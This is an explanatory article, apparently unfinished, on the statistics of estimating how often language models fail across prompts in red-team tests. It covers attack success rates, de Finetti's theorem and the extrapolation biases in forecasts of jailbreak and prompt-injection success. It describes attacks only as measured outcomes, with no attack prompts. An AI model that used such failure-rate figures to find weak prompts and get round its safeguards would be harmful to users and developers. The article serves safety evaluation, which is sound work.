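# Estimating how often a model fails across prompts from early red-team samples

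## What is a model's failure rate on a set of prompts?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find out how it breaks. The term comes from cybersecurity. For language models, it mostly means typing prompts and checking the responses, which is narrower than the original sense, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is broader and covers any organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system. It adds that testers often work under controlled conditions and alongside the system's developers.

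Red teams often need only one bad output. If a chatbot explains even once how to build a weapon, the developer has something to fix, whatever the failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this kind of existence proof from red teaming as measurement, which aims to estimate a rate. Developers increasingly want the rate as well. A red team may be able to make only perhaps ten attempts on each of a hundred prompts. After release, users may send the model some of those prompts thousands of times, along with many that nobody tested. Forecasting those later failures from the small early sample requires statistics, mostly because prompts differ enormously in how easily they produce a bad output. It also requires a clear definition of what the percentage measures.

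### Attempts and judges

An attempt is one run of a prompt through the model. Two attempts on the same prompt can end differently because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the output should not vary.

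In practice, the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can change the sums slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

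Refusals can vary between runs of the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict across the 20 runs, so a single attempt is a poor guide to how the model responds to those prompts.

The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define the judge as a function that maps each output to 1 or 0. Papers on attacks are written from the attacker's point of view, so they call a 1 a success and report an attack success rate (ASR). For the developer, a 1 is a failure, because the model gave the output that the red team was testing for.

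The choice of which responses score a 1 can change the failure rate a lot. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for copyrighted content, drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 attempts. The failure rate is 35% if only full answers count, and 90% if partial answers count too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows the same sensitivity across a whole test of 90 prompts, each run 100 times at temperature 0. The open model GPT-OSS 20B failed in 1.3% of attempts when only harmful outputs counted, and in 7.8% when gibberish and other non-refusals counted too. Judges also make mistakes, but we assume for now that the rule is fixed and the judge always applies it correctly.

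### From attempts to rates

With the rule fixed, each prompt i has a failure probability p_i, the chance that a single attempt on it produces a failure. Changing the model or its settings, such as the temperature or system prompt, can change p_i. Broadwater assumes that each attempt fails with probability p_i, independently of all other attempts. Most of the same results follow from the weaker assumption that the order of the attempts carries no information.

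The pooled rate is all failures divided by all attempts, regardless of prompt. Published figures are often pooled rates. In one test from the *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests 10 times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. If every non-refusal is a failure, that makes about 59 failures in 610 attempts, a pooled rate of 9.7%.

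Those 59 failures could have come from six prompts that the model complies with almost every time, or from 59 prompts that it complied with once each. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, but the share of prompts with at least one failure is 10% in the first and 97% in the second.

F(k) is the share of prompts on which the model fails at least once in k attempts, and U(k) = 1 − F(k) is the share on which it doesn't fail in any of them. F(k) appears in papers as ASR@k, or as pass@k when the event being counted is a solved problem. F(1) is the average failure probability across the prompts, and F(k) never decreases as k grows.

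### Four questions behind one phrase

A model's failure rate can mean the average chance that it fails on a single attempt at a new prompt, drawn from whatever population of prompts matters. This average is useful to someone who expects varied traffic with little repetition and wants to know how many bad outputs to expect per thousand requests. The pooled rate from a red-team test estimates it, provided that the tested prompts resemble the new ones and each got the same number of attempts. Even then, the average over the tested prompts is a different quantity from the average over the population they came from. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide to AI evaluation, distinguishes the corresponding quantities for ordinary benchmarks as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because a different draw of questions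 would have given a different score.

Someone worried about a persistent attacker wants F(k) instead, because such an attacker can retry many times and needs only one success. The gap between the average and F(k) can be large in real tests. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page that the model reads while working for a user. Professional red-teamers supplied attacks for 129 web environments, with ten attempts on each. With extended thinking on and the extra safeguards off, the model failed in 31.5% of attempts and at least once in 62.8% of environments.

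The two measures can rank models differently. In the same test and setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 50.7% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 40.0%, but Opus 4.7 failed at least once in 78.3% of environments and Sonnet 4.6 in 76.0%. That 2.3-point gap is about three environments, too few to conclude much from. Still, we would expect this kind of reversal if Sonnet's failures are concentrated in fewer environments.

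Mixing up the two measures has led to bad comparisons. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) worked on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from the best of 392 outputs per prompt and the 31% from a single output per prompt. With 392 tries, a prompt that fails only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once. The new method may have been better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

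Sometimes the question is about a single prompt, such as a jailbreak that spreads on a forum and that thousands of people will paste in. If the model's failure probability on that prompt, p_i, is 0.1% and the model receives it a million times, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures, regardless of the average over other prompts.

If one failure would be a catastrophe, the developer cares only about the highest failure probability among all the prompts that the model will ever receive. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* estimates a failure probability for each of many prompts, in some cases by sampling a large number of outputs per prompt, and then studies the highest values. It does this because an evaluation may cover thousands of queries while a deployed model may process billions a day, and the highest failure probability usually rises with the number of prompts.

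### An example with nothing hidden

The answers to these questions would not converge however many attempts the red team made. The easiest way to see this is with a made-up model, because nothing about it is unknown.

The made-up model needs a distribution of failure probabilities over prompts, which statisticians call the mixing distribution. The Beta distribution is a common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The mean is a/(a+b). For a given mean, a larger a + b puts more of the prompts close to the mean. When a is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, so many prompts have tiny failure probabilities. The Beta distribution is flexible and the arithmetic is easy, but there is no reason specific to language models to choose it.

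In this fictional example, a model's failure probabilities across prompts follow a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution. The mean is 0.2/2 = 10%, but only about one prompt in seven has a failure probability between 5% and 15%. Half of the prompts fail less than 1.4% of the time, and about 29% fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. About one prompt in twenty fails more than half the time, and these prompts produce roughly a third of all failures.

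Here are the four questions again, with exact knowledge of the distribution.

| Question | Answer for Beta(0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|
| How often does a fresh prompt fail when tried once? | 10% |
| What share of prompts fail within k attempts? | 34% for k = 10; 57% for k = 100; 73% for k = 1,000 |
| How often does one given prompt fail? | Depends on the prompt: almost never for many, more than half the time for a few |
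| How often do the worst prompts fail? | At least 78% of the time for the worst 1% of prompts |

A prompt with failure probability p produces no failures in k independent attempts with probability (1−p)^k. U(k) is the average of this probability over all prompts, and the F(k) row lists 1 − U(k). For a Beta distribution, U(k) is a product of k fractions, here 1.8/2 × 2.8/3 × 3.8/4 and so on. The first ten multiply to 0.66, so F(10) = 34%.

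F(10) is low for ten attempts at an average of 10% each because repeated failures on the same prompt count only once. A prompt that fails 60% of the time produces about six failures in ten attempts but adds only one prompt to F(10), and a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly add nothing. A second fictional model has failure probabilities that follow Beta(20, 180). Its mean is also 10%, but nearly all of its prompts fail between 6% and 14% of the time, and its F(10) is 64%. A test with one attempt per prompt couldn't tell these two models apart.

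Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 malicious prompts on two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, taking 49 outputs per prompt under each of many sampling settings. The average failure rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Their histograms of per-prompt probabilities show that at higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to fail, but more moved from practically zero to a small positive probability, which can add up to a substantial chance of at least one failure over 49 attempts.

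The last row of the table also depends on the number of prompts. If 100 prompts have failure probabilities drawn from Beta(0.2, 1.8), the highest will typically be a little above 80%. With 10,000 prompts, the highest will typically be above 98%, even though the model and the average failure probability of 10% are unchanged.

Suppose a red team tests this model without knowing that its failure probabilities follow Beta(0.2, 1.8). It draws 100 prompts from the distribution and makes 10 attempts on each, 1,000 in all. On average it will see 100 failures, but the count depends partly on which prompts it drew. The mean failure probability of 100 random prompts has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points around the true 10%. In an average run, about 66 prompts show no failures, 12 show one, 7 show two, and 15 show three or more. The red team can't distinguish among the 66 prompts with no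 failures from these results, even though about seven of them fail less than once in a million attempts and about seven others fail more than once in twenty.

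## What does de Finetti's theorem say about repeated attempts on a prompt?

Suppose a tester plans to run one prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation. The tester might think the model is as likely to fail on only the second and seventh attempts as on only the first and fourth, or on any other two. If the same is true for every other number of failures, statisticians call the sequence of results exchangeable, meaning that reordering the results does not change the sequence's probability.

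Ten attempts have 1,024 possible sequences of passes and failures, and in general the tester would need a separate probability for each. Under exchangeability, all sequences with the same number of failures have the same probability, so the tester needs only 11 probabilities, one for each number of failures from zero to ten.

Bruno de Finetti presented the idea at a congress in Bologna in 1928. Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated his paper into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. Throws of a coin meet his condition if someone always throws it the same way, even if nobody is sure that the coin is fair. A marksman's shots don't meet it, because practice improves the aim and fatigue spoils it, so hits tend to cluster. A red-teamer who rewrites the prompt after every refusal is much like the marksman. For now, we assume that every attempt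 sends the same text to the same model with the same settings.

### Exchangeable attempts can depend on each other

Independent attempts with a constant failure probability p are always exchangeable. A sequence of n attempts with s failures has probability p^s × (1−p)^(n−s), and the order doesn't enter into it. The reverse isn't true, as the fictional model with failure probabilities from Beta(0.2, 1.8) shows. Draw one of its prompts at random and run it twice:

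| First two attempts | Same random prompt | Independent attempts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Failure, no failure | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| No failure, failure | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| No failure, no failure | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The two middle rows match in both columns, so both kinds of sequence are exchangeable. But two failures in a row on the same random prompt are four times as likely as under independence. A prompt with failure probability p fails twice with probability p², and the average of p² over these prompts is 0.04, while the square of the average p is 0.01. The difference, 0.03, is the variance of the failure probabilities, which would be zero if every prompt had the same failure probability.

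With the same numbers, the first attempt fails with probability 0.10. The second fails with probability 0.04/0.10 = 0.40 after a failure and 0.06/0.90 = 0.067 after a non-failure. The probability changes because the first result is evidence about which prompt the tester drew, and a failure makes it more likely that the prompt is one that fails often. The first output has no effect on the second, which comes from a separate conversation. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe dependence in general this way. Each observation carries information about the rest, but the observations don't have to influence each other physically. Once the tester knows p for the prompt, the attempts are independent, so earlier results no longer help predict later ones.

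### The theorem

De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of failures and non-failures has this structure. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the result as follows. For any such sequence there is exactly one distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ p^s (1−p)^(n−s) dμ(p), with p running from 0 to 1.

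Here x_1 to x_n are the results of the first n attempts, with 1 for a failure and 0 for no failure, and s is the number of failures. If the attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of these results is p^s (1−p)^(n−s). The mixing distribution μ assigns a weight to each possible value of p, and the integral with dμ(p) averages this probability over all values of p using those weights.

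With only two kinds of prompt, the integral is a sum of two terms. If half of all prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, the probability that two attempts on the same prompt both fail is ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. For the fictional model, μ is Beta(0.2, 1.8), and the integral gives the left-hand column of the table.

The theorem assumes a symmetry in the order of the attempts and derives a hidden failure probability from it. That probability need not physically exist, as in Pólya's urn, to which *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) applies the theorem. The urn starts with one red ball and nine black balls, and each ball drawn goes back with five more of the same colour. The first ball is red with probability 1/10. After a red ball, the urn holds 6 red balls out of 15, so the next is red with probability 0.40. After a black ball, the probability is 1/15, or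 0.067. If red stands for a failure, these probabilities match those in the fictional model, and the two also match for sequences of any length.

In the urn, each draw changes the odds of the next one, whereas in the fictional model each prompt has a fixed failure probability that the tester doesn't know. A tester can't tell the two apart from the results, however long the record. The reason to prefer fixed probabilities for a language model is that its weights don't change between conversations and nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

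### Why it holds

*Unknown Quantum States* (Caves, Fuchs and Schack, 2001) reproduces a short proof by Heath and Sudderth that uses only an urn model. If the tester makes a very large number of attempts, M, and m of them are failures, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the m failures among the M attempts equally likely. The first few attempts are therefore like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of M balls, m of which are marked as failures.

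The first two attempts are then both failures with probability m/M × (m−1)/(M−1). Suppose a tenth of the balls are failures. With 10 balls the probability is 0, because there is only one failure to draw. It is 0.0091 with 100 balls and 0.0099 with 1,000. As the urn grows, it approaches 0.01, the value for independent draws, because removing one ball from a large urn barely changes the fraction of failures left. Likewise, the probability of any short sequence of n draws with s failures approaches p^s (1−p)^(n−s), where p is the fraction of failures in the urn.

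The tester doesn't know the fraction m/M in advance, so they have to average over its possible values. As M grows, the distribution of this fraction converges to μ. The p in the formula is therefore the fraction of attempts that would fail in the long run.

The proof also explains why there is only one μ. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, works with the averages of p, p², p³ and so on, which are the probabilities that the first one, two or three attempts all fail. For the fictional model they are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.022. The infinite list of these averages determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Swapping failures and non-failures turns the list into U(1), U(2), U(3) and so on, since U(k) is the average of (1−p)^k. A red team that knew U(k) for every k would therefore know the whole mixing distribution. Ten attempts per prompt cover only the first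 ten values.

The same reasoning works with more than two verdicts. Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem to much more general outcomes, as *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) notes in its review of the classical results. If a judge sorts outputs into refusals, partial answers and full answers, each prompt has three probabilities that add up to 1, and μ becomes a distribution over these triples.

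### A belief about one prompt, or a fact about many

There are two ways to read μ, and they support different conclusions.

For de Finetti, μ described a belief. He held that probabilities express what someone knows, so the idea of an "unknown probability" existing in the world made no sense to him. In Fortini and Petrone's account, exchangeability also describes the observer's information. Their example is an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. Nobody picked the contents at random, but an observer who considers the order of the draws uninformative will reason as if someone had. Caves and colleagues use roulette to show that two people can reasonably disagree. A player who has measured the ball's speed will assign the numbers different probabilities from a player who hasn't, and neither set is the true one. In red teaming, a developer who remembers that a prompt appeared in the model's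 refusal training could reasonably start from a different μ for that prompt than an outside tester would.

The belief reading works even when there is only one prompt. The tester starts with some μ and updates it after each attempt. If μ starts as Beta(0.2, 1.8), then after r failures and t non-failures the probability that the next attempt fails is (0.2 + r)/(2 + r + t). If the tester initially considers every p equally likely, the formula becomes (1 + r)/(2 + r + t). De Finetti also derived the second formula and complained that people often used and "even abused" it, since it is exact only for that starting belief. The starting belief matters a lot in small samples. After ten attempts without a failure, the first formula gives 1.7% for the next attempt and the second gives 8.3%. After 1,000 attempts with 100 failures, both give about 10%. Caves and colleagues describe this kind of convergence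 as how observers with different starting beliefs come to agree, provided that neither has ruled out the relevant values of p from the start.

On the population reading, μ describes how failure probabilities actually vary across prompts. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) traces a link that Lindley and Novick noticed in 1981 between exchangeability and the statistician Ronald Fisher's idea of subpopulations. On this reading, "57% of prompts fail within 100 attempts" is a claim about the prompts. It can be false, and someone can check it by making enough attempts.

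To learn about a population, however, the red team needs many prompts, and how it picks them matters. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’*, infers the make-up of a population from a sample under two conditions, exchangeability and "ignorability". Roughly, ignorability means that how the sample came about carries no information about the outcomes. A red team violates this condition if it keeps the prompts that worked last time and drops the rest. It can still update its beliefs about each prompt it kept, but it can't assume that results vary across those prompts as they would across the population.

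Red-team estimates of F(k) use the population reading, because F(k) is a share of prompts. The two readings coincide when a tester knows the population's mixing distribution and draws a prompt at random, because that distribution is then also the sensible belief about the prompt before the first attempt. Results on other prompts can therefore inform estimates for a prompt that has had only a few attempts. The readings no longer coincide when the tester picks a prompt by hand because it looks promising.

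### Ten attempts on one prompt, or one attempt on ten

Attempts are independent if the tester draws a new random prompt for each one, but not if the tester draws one random prompt and reuses it. If the fictional model gets one random prompt ten times, all ten attempts share the same p, so their results tend to agree, and the probability of no failures is 0.66. If it gets ten random prompts once each, every attempt has its own independently drawn p and a 10% chance of failure, so the probability of no failures is 0.9^10, or 0.35. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

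The precision of a pooled failure rate from 1,000 attempts therefore depends on how many prompts they cover. One attempt on each of 1,000 fresh prompts gives a standard error (the typical size of the rate's random error) of 0.95 percentage points. Ten attempts on each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 1.9 points, the same as one attempt on each of 250 fresh prompts. This is larger than the 1.7 points for the average failure probability of 100 random prompts because it also includes random variation in the outcomes of individual attempts.

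Fresh prompts are clearly better if only the average matters. But a red team that tries each prompt once can't distinguish Beta(0.2, 1.8) from Beta(20, 180), so it has to repeat some prompts to learn about repeated attempts. Running 500 prompts twice each is a compromise. The standard error of the pooled rate is only 1.1 points, and the share of prompts on which the model fails both times estimates the average of p².

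Calling the single attempts independent also assumes that the average failure rate is known. If a tester doesn't know whether the model fails on 1% or 20% of fresh prompts, the first result is some evidence about the second. For that tester, the attempts are exchangeable but not independent, and the mixing distribution expresses a belief about the overall average. The same test can therefore involve both readings, a population of prompts and a belief about that population.

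### A table of prompts and attempts

A red team's results form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each attempt. Treating all the cells as one exchangeable sequence would be a mistake. Suppose we run two random prompts twice each on the fictional model. The probability that the first prompt fails both times and the second never fails is 0.04 × 0.84 = 0.034. The probability that each prompt fails on its first attempt only is 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Both tables contain two failures in four attempts, so full exchangeability would require equal probabilities, but the first table is more than nine times as likely.

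The tester can usually defend a weaker symmetry called partial exchangeability. The order of attempts within a row carries no information, but moving a result to another row changes the probability. Fortini and Petrone review versions of de Finetti's theorem for several experiments that run side by side, as they do here. Each row has its own failure probability p_i, and given those probabilities, all the attempts in the table are independent. If the tester also judges that whole rows could be shuffled without losing information, the p_i are exchangeable too, and the theorem applies to them as well. They then behave like independent draws from an unknown mixing distribution.

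Estimates of F(k) usually start from this two-level structure, and they require only the number of failures in each row of the table. The order within a row doesn't matter, but the counts should not be summed across rows before estimating.

Attempts in the same column may also be related, for example if the third attempt on every prompt uses the same random seed or the same variant of the system prompt. The tester can then move columns only as a whole, as with rows. Gavalakis and colleagues point to the Aldous-Hoover theorem, a version of de Finetti's theorem for such tables. In most red-team tests, it is simpler to randomise the settings separately for each attempt so that the column number doesn't matter.

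### When the sequence has to stop

The theorem applies to exchangeable sequences that can be extended indefinitely. For a short sequence that can't, it may fail completely. If we draw both items without replacement from an urn holding one failure and one non-failure, the two possible orders each have probability ½, so the pair is exchangeable. Suppose the pair were a mixture over failure probabilities p. Two failures never happen, so the average of p² must be 0, which means p is always 0. Two non-failures never happen either, so the average of (1−p)² must be 0, which means p is always 1. No distribution of p can satisfy both conditions.

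The two draws are negatively correlated. A mixture of independent attempts can't produce that, because sharing an unknown p can only make attempts positively correlated or leave them uncorrelated. The pair also can't be part of an exchangeable sequence of three. Among any three results at least two must match, so some pair would match some of the time. By exchangeability, every pair would then match some of the time, including the first two, which never do. Requiring longer sequences rules out milder negative correlations too. Caves and colleagues connect the requirement that a sequence be extendable with the idea that the future will look like the past, rather than like its opposite.

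Any finite exchangeable sequence of n results is exactly a mixture of draws without replacement from urns of n balls, rather than of independent attempts with fixed probabilities. When the sequence is long and the tester looks only at its beginning, drawing without replacement makes little difference. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds that difference. With two possible outcomes, the distribution of the first k results is within 4k/n of some mixture of independent attempts. This distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so no probability is off by more than 2k/n.

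If a tester makes ten attempts on a prompt and could in principle have made 1,000 exchangeable ones, the mixture formula therefore gives the probability of any event to within 2 percentage points. If 10,000 were possible, it is at most 0.2 points off. Diaconis and Freedman have a second bound, k(k−1)/n, which holds for any number of possible outcomes and is tighter for fewer than five attempts. For the two-ball urn, this bound equals 1, which means a gap of at most 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.5. The closest mixture, independent draws with p = ½, yields one failure and one non-failure half the time, while the urn always does.

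The growth of these bounds with k and n can't be improved either. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates Diaconis and Freedman's lower bound for an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, where the gap grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of balls drawn.

Assuming an infinite sequence of attempts on a prompt is harmless, because the tester can always run the prompt again. No one will make infinitely many attempts, but *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) defends infinite sequences as "useful fictions" when the infinity makes no qualitative difference to the analysis. It compares the mixture formula to other convenient approximations in statistics, such as using a Poisson distribution for a large binomial sample.

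The rows of the table need more care because a red team that draws 100 prompts without repeats from a library of 500 uses a fifth of the library. With k = 100 and n = 500, the bound allows errors of up to 40 percentage points, too loose to be useful. But the bound is for the worst-case event, and the average is affected much less. The part of the average's error that comes from the choice of prompts is about 10% smaller than it would be with an endless library. Treating the library as endless is therefore slightly too cautious if the question is about those 500 prompts, and correct if they are themselves a random sample from a wider population that the red team wants to know about.

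### Exchangeable questions in a benchmark

In June 2026, *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* applied the theorem to ordinary AI testing, where the standard margins of error assume independence. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) ran six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families once on each of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A subject corresponds to a prompt in red teaming, and a question to an attempt. A model that gets one law question right is more likely to get the next one right, so the answers within a subject aren't independent.

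Lin and colleagues split the error in a score into two parts. One is the luck of the individual questions, given the model's underlying accuracy in each subject. The other is the luck of the subjects, which comes from the mixing distribution. They prove that the probability of an error of t or more is at most

2 exp(−t² / (2(V + σ²))).

V, the term for the individual questions, is a quarter of the sum of c_i², where c_i is the most that changing answer i could move the score. For a plain average of n right-or-wrong answers, each c_i is 1/n and V is 1/(4n), which shrinks as n grows. σ² bounds how much the mixing distribution can make the score vary, and more questions from the same subjects don't reduce it. A red team has the same problem when it makes thousands of attempts on a handful of prompts.

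To estimate σ², they grouped the subjects into four broad domains and fitted a Beta distribution to the subject accuracies in each, which applies the population reading. For the average of the 57 subject scores, the usual formula for independent answers gives a 95% margin of 0.7 to 0.8 points either way, depending on the model, while their method gives 3.3 to 5.3 points. Some of the increase comes from the method's use of upper bounds at several steps, which is deliberately cautious. But most of it comes from real differences between subjects, since the ordinary standard error of an average, calculated from the spread of the subject scores they report, already gives margins of 2.5 to 4.4 points.

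The wider margin is appropriate for what NIST calls generalized accuracy, which treats the 57 subjects as a sample of those a model might face. Differences between subjects add no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy on these 57 alone.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the data were compatible with the theorem. Infinite exchangeability implies that two results from the same subject can't be negatively correlated, so a clearly negative correlation would be evidence against it. With one answer per question, they couldn't measure the correlation between two particular questions, so they randomly split each subject's questions into two halves and checked whether subjects with high scores in one half also had high scores in the other. Averaged over 500 splits, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 across models and domains. The differences between subjects are evidently stable, and the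 fitted Beta distributions describe more than noise.

Still, passing this check is weak evidence for exchangeability. Lin and colleagues say that one finite benchmark run can't prove exchangeability, and that positive correlation is only a necessary condition. Pairs of attempts on a prompt would probably pass even if the model's failure probability drifted during the test, because the model would still tend to fail more often on some prompts than on others. Lin and colleagues' margins also leave out any errors in MMLU's answer key and the uncertainty in the fitted Beta distributions, some of which rest on few subjects. A red team with repeated attempts can run the check directly by comparing how often two attempts on the same prompt both fail with the square of the pooled rate. In the fictional model, these values are 0.04 and 0.01.

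σ² disappears in one case, when a tester scores a random subset of a fixed list to estimate the score for the whole list. The subset and the list share the same underlying accuracies, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. With 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the score lands within 1.54 points of the full score at least 95% of the time, whatever the mixing distribution. In the actual data, at least 95% of random subsets scored within 1.11 points of the full score for each of the six models. A red team could use the same bound to save money by running only a random subset of a long list of prompts, with one attempt each. But the margin is the same for every failure rate, so it is of little use when the rate is around 1%.

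## Why does extrapolating from the first attempts go wrong?

After ten attempts on each of 100 prompts, a red team can count the prompts on which the model has failed at least once. To estimate how many it would fail on within 100 attempts per prompt, the team has to extrapolate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unbiased formula for F(k) needs at least k attempts on every prompt. With ten attempts per prompt, the team can use it only up to F(10).

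Two common shortcuts are homogeneous extrapolation, which gives every prompt the pooled failure rate, and plug-in extrapolation, which treats each prompt's observed failure frequency over ten attempts as its true failure probability. For the fictional model with failure probabilities from Beta(0.2, 1.8), the true value of F(100) is 57%, but homogeneous extrapolation puts it above 99.99% and plug-in extrapolation puts it at 34%.

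### Giving every prompt the average

If every prompt had the same probability m of failing on each attempt, the chance of a prompt getting through k attempts without a failure would be (1−m)^k, so F(k) would be 1 − (1−m)^k. Homogeneous extrapolation uses this formula with the pooled rate as m. For a pooled rate of 10%, it gives F(10) = 65% and F(100) = 99.997%.

The formula's estimate is too high whenever prompts differ in how often they fail. Suppose half of the prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time. The average failure rate is 10%, so the formula approaches 100% as k grows, but F(k) can never exceed 50%. After ten attempts, the formula gives 65%, while F(10) is 45%.

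To prove this in general, plot (1−p)^k against p for some k of at least 2. The curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, because its second derivative, k(k−1)(1−p)^(k−2), is never negative for p between 0 and 1. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at the average failure probability m gives, for every p,

(1−p)^k ≥ (1−m)^k − k(1−m)^(k−1) × (p − m).

Averaging both sides over all prompts turns the left side into U(k) and removes the last term on the right, because p − m averages to zero. This gives U(k) ≥ (1−m)^k, so F(k) ≤ 1 − (1−m)^k. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The two sides are equal only if k is 1 or all prompts have the same failure probability. For k = 2, the gap is exactly the variance of the failure probabilities, which is 0.03 in the fictional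 model.

Homogeneous extrapolation overshoots more when failure rates vary more across prompts. For the other fictional model, Beta(20, 180), the true F(100) is 99.98%, so the extrapolation is almost exactly right. For Beta(0.2, 1.8), it is more than 42 points too high. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, because even if the pooled rate came out two standard errors too low, at 6.2%, the forecast would still be 99.8%.

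Anthropic's prompt-injection test shows the same error in real data. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of attempts. At that rate, the homogeneous formula gives a 97.7% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, but the model failed at least once in only 62.8% of environments. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formula gives 99.9%, and the actual figure was 76.0%.

### Taking each prompt's record at face value

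Plug-in extrapolation lets prompts differ, which seems to solve this problem. For a prompt with r failures in n attempts, it computes 1 − (1 − r/n)^k, then averages over prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier jailbreaking papers used this approach.

The extrapolation goes wrong on prompts that haven't failed yet. For them r is 0, so the formula gives a 0% chance of failure however large k is. In an average test of the fictional model, 66 of the 100 prompts have no failures, so the forecast can't exceed 34% for any k. Under the formula, each of the other 34 prompts is almost certain to fail within 100 attempts, since even one failure in ten gives an observed frequency of 10%. The plug-in forecast is therefore 34% for 100 attempts, for 1,000 and for a million.

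Observed frequencies are right on average, but the errors in forecasts based on them don't cancel out. Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time. In ten attempts it shows no failures about 90% of the time, and the plug-in forecast of its chance of failing within 100 attempts is then zero. Otherwise it almost always shows one failure, and the forecast is close to 100%. These forecasts average 9.6%, but the true chance is 63%.

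Jensen's inequality explains this error too. The observed frequency r/n scatters around the true p, and (1−x)^k is convex, so the average of (1 − r/n)^k over the team's possible results is at least (1−p)^k. On average, plug-in extrapolation therefore overstates each prompt's chance of having no failures and understates F(k). The two shortcuts err in opposite directions because homogeneous extrapolation ignores real variation between prompts, while plug-in extrapolation adds sampling noise to it. In the fictional model, the true failure probabilities have a variance of 0.03, which homogeneous extrapolation replaces with 0. The frequencies observed in ten attempts have a variance of 0.036, which is only slightly too high, but two thirds of them are exactly zero.

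*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the bias in tests of programming ability, which count correct solutions rather than failures. It calls the plug-in formula "a consistent underestimate" and reports that the gap doesn't fully close even with n attempts recorded, where n is more than five times k. The formula is equivalent to drawing k results with replacement from the n recorded ones, so if all ten recorded results are clean, it estimates a zero chance of failure for any k.

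Feng and colleagues measured the size of the error on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. The attacks rewrite the request at random for each attempt, so a prompt here means a request, and its failure probability is an average over the rewrites. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then made forecasts from small parts of the data. With 100 attempts per request, the plug-in forecast of F(1,000) was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the twelfth, the forecast and the true value were both 100%. The average error was 12 percentage points, and the largest was nearly 23, with a forecast of 65.4% against a true value of 88.0%. Forecasts from smaller samples were worse. In one combination, where the true value of F(50) was 93.3%, the forecast was 70.6% with ten attempts per request and 81.7% with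 20.

One of their combinations shows both errors. The attack ADV-LLM, run against GPT-4.1-mini, worked on 75.2% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to the more lenient judge and 72.2% according to the stricter one. With the more lenient judge, the plug-in forecast from 100 attempts was too low, at 63.4%. The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues fitted to this case has a mean of about 27%, and homogeneous extrapolation from that mean would predict far too high a rate, 99.99% after only 30 attempts.

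### The exact answer for a Beta mixture

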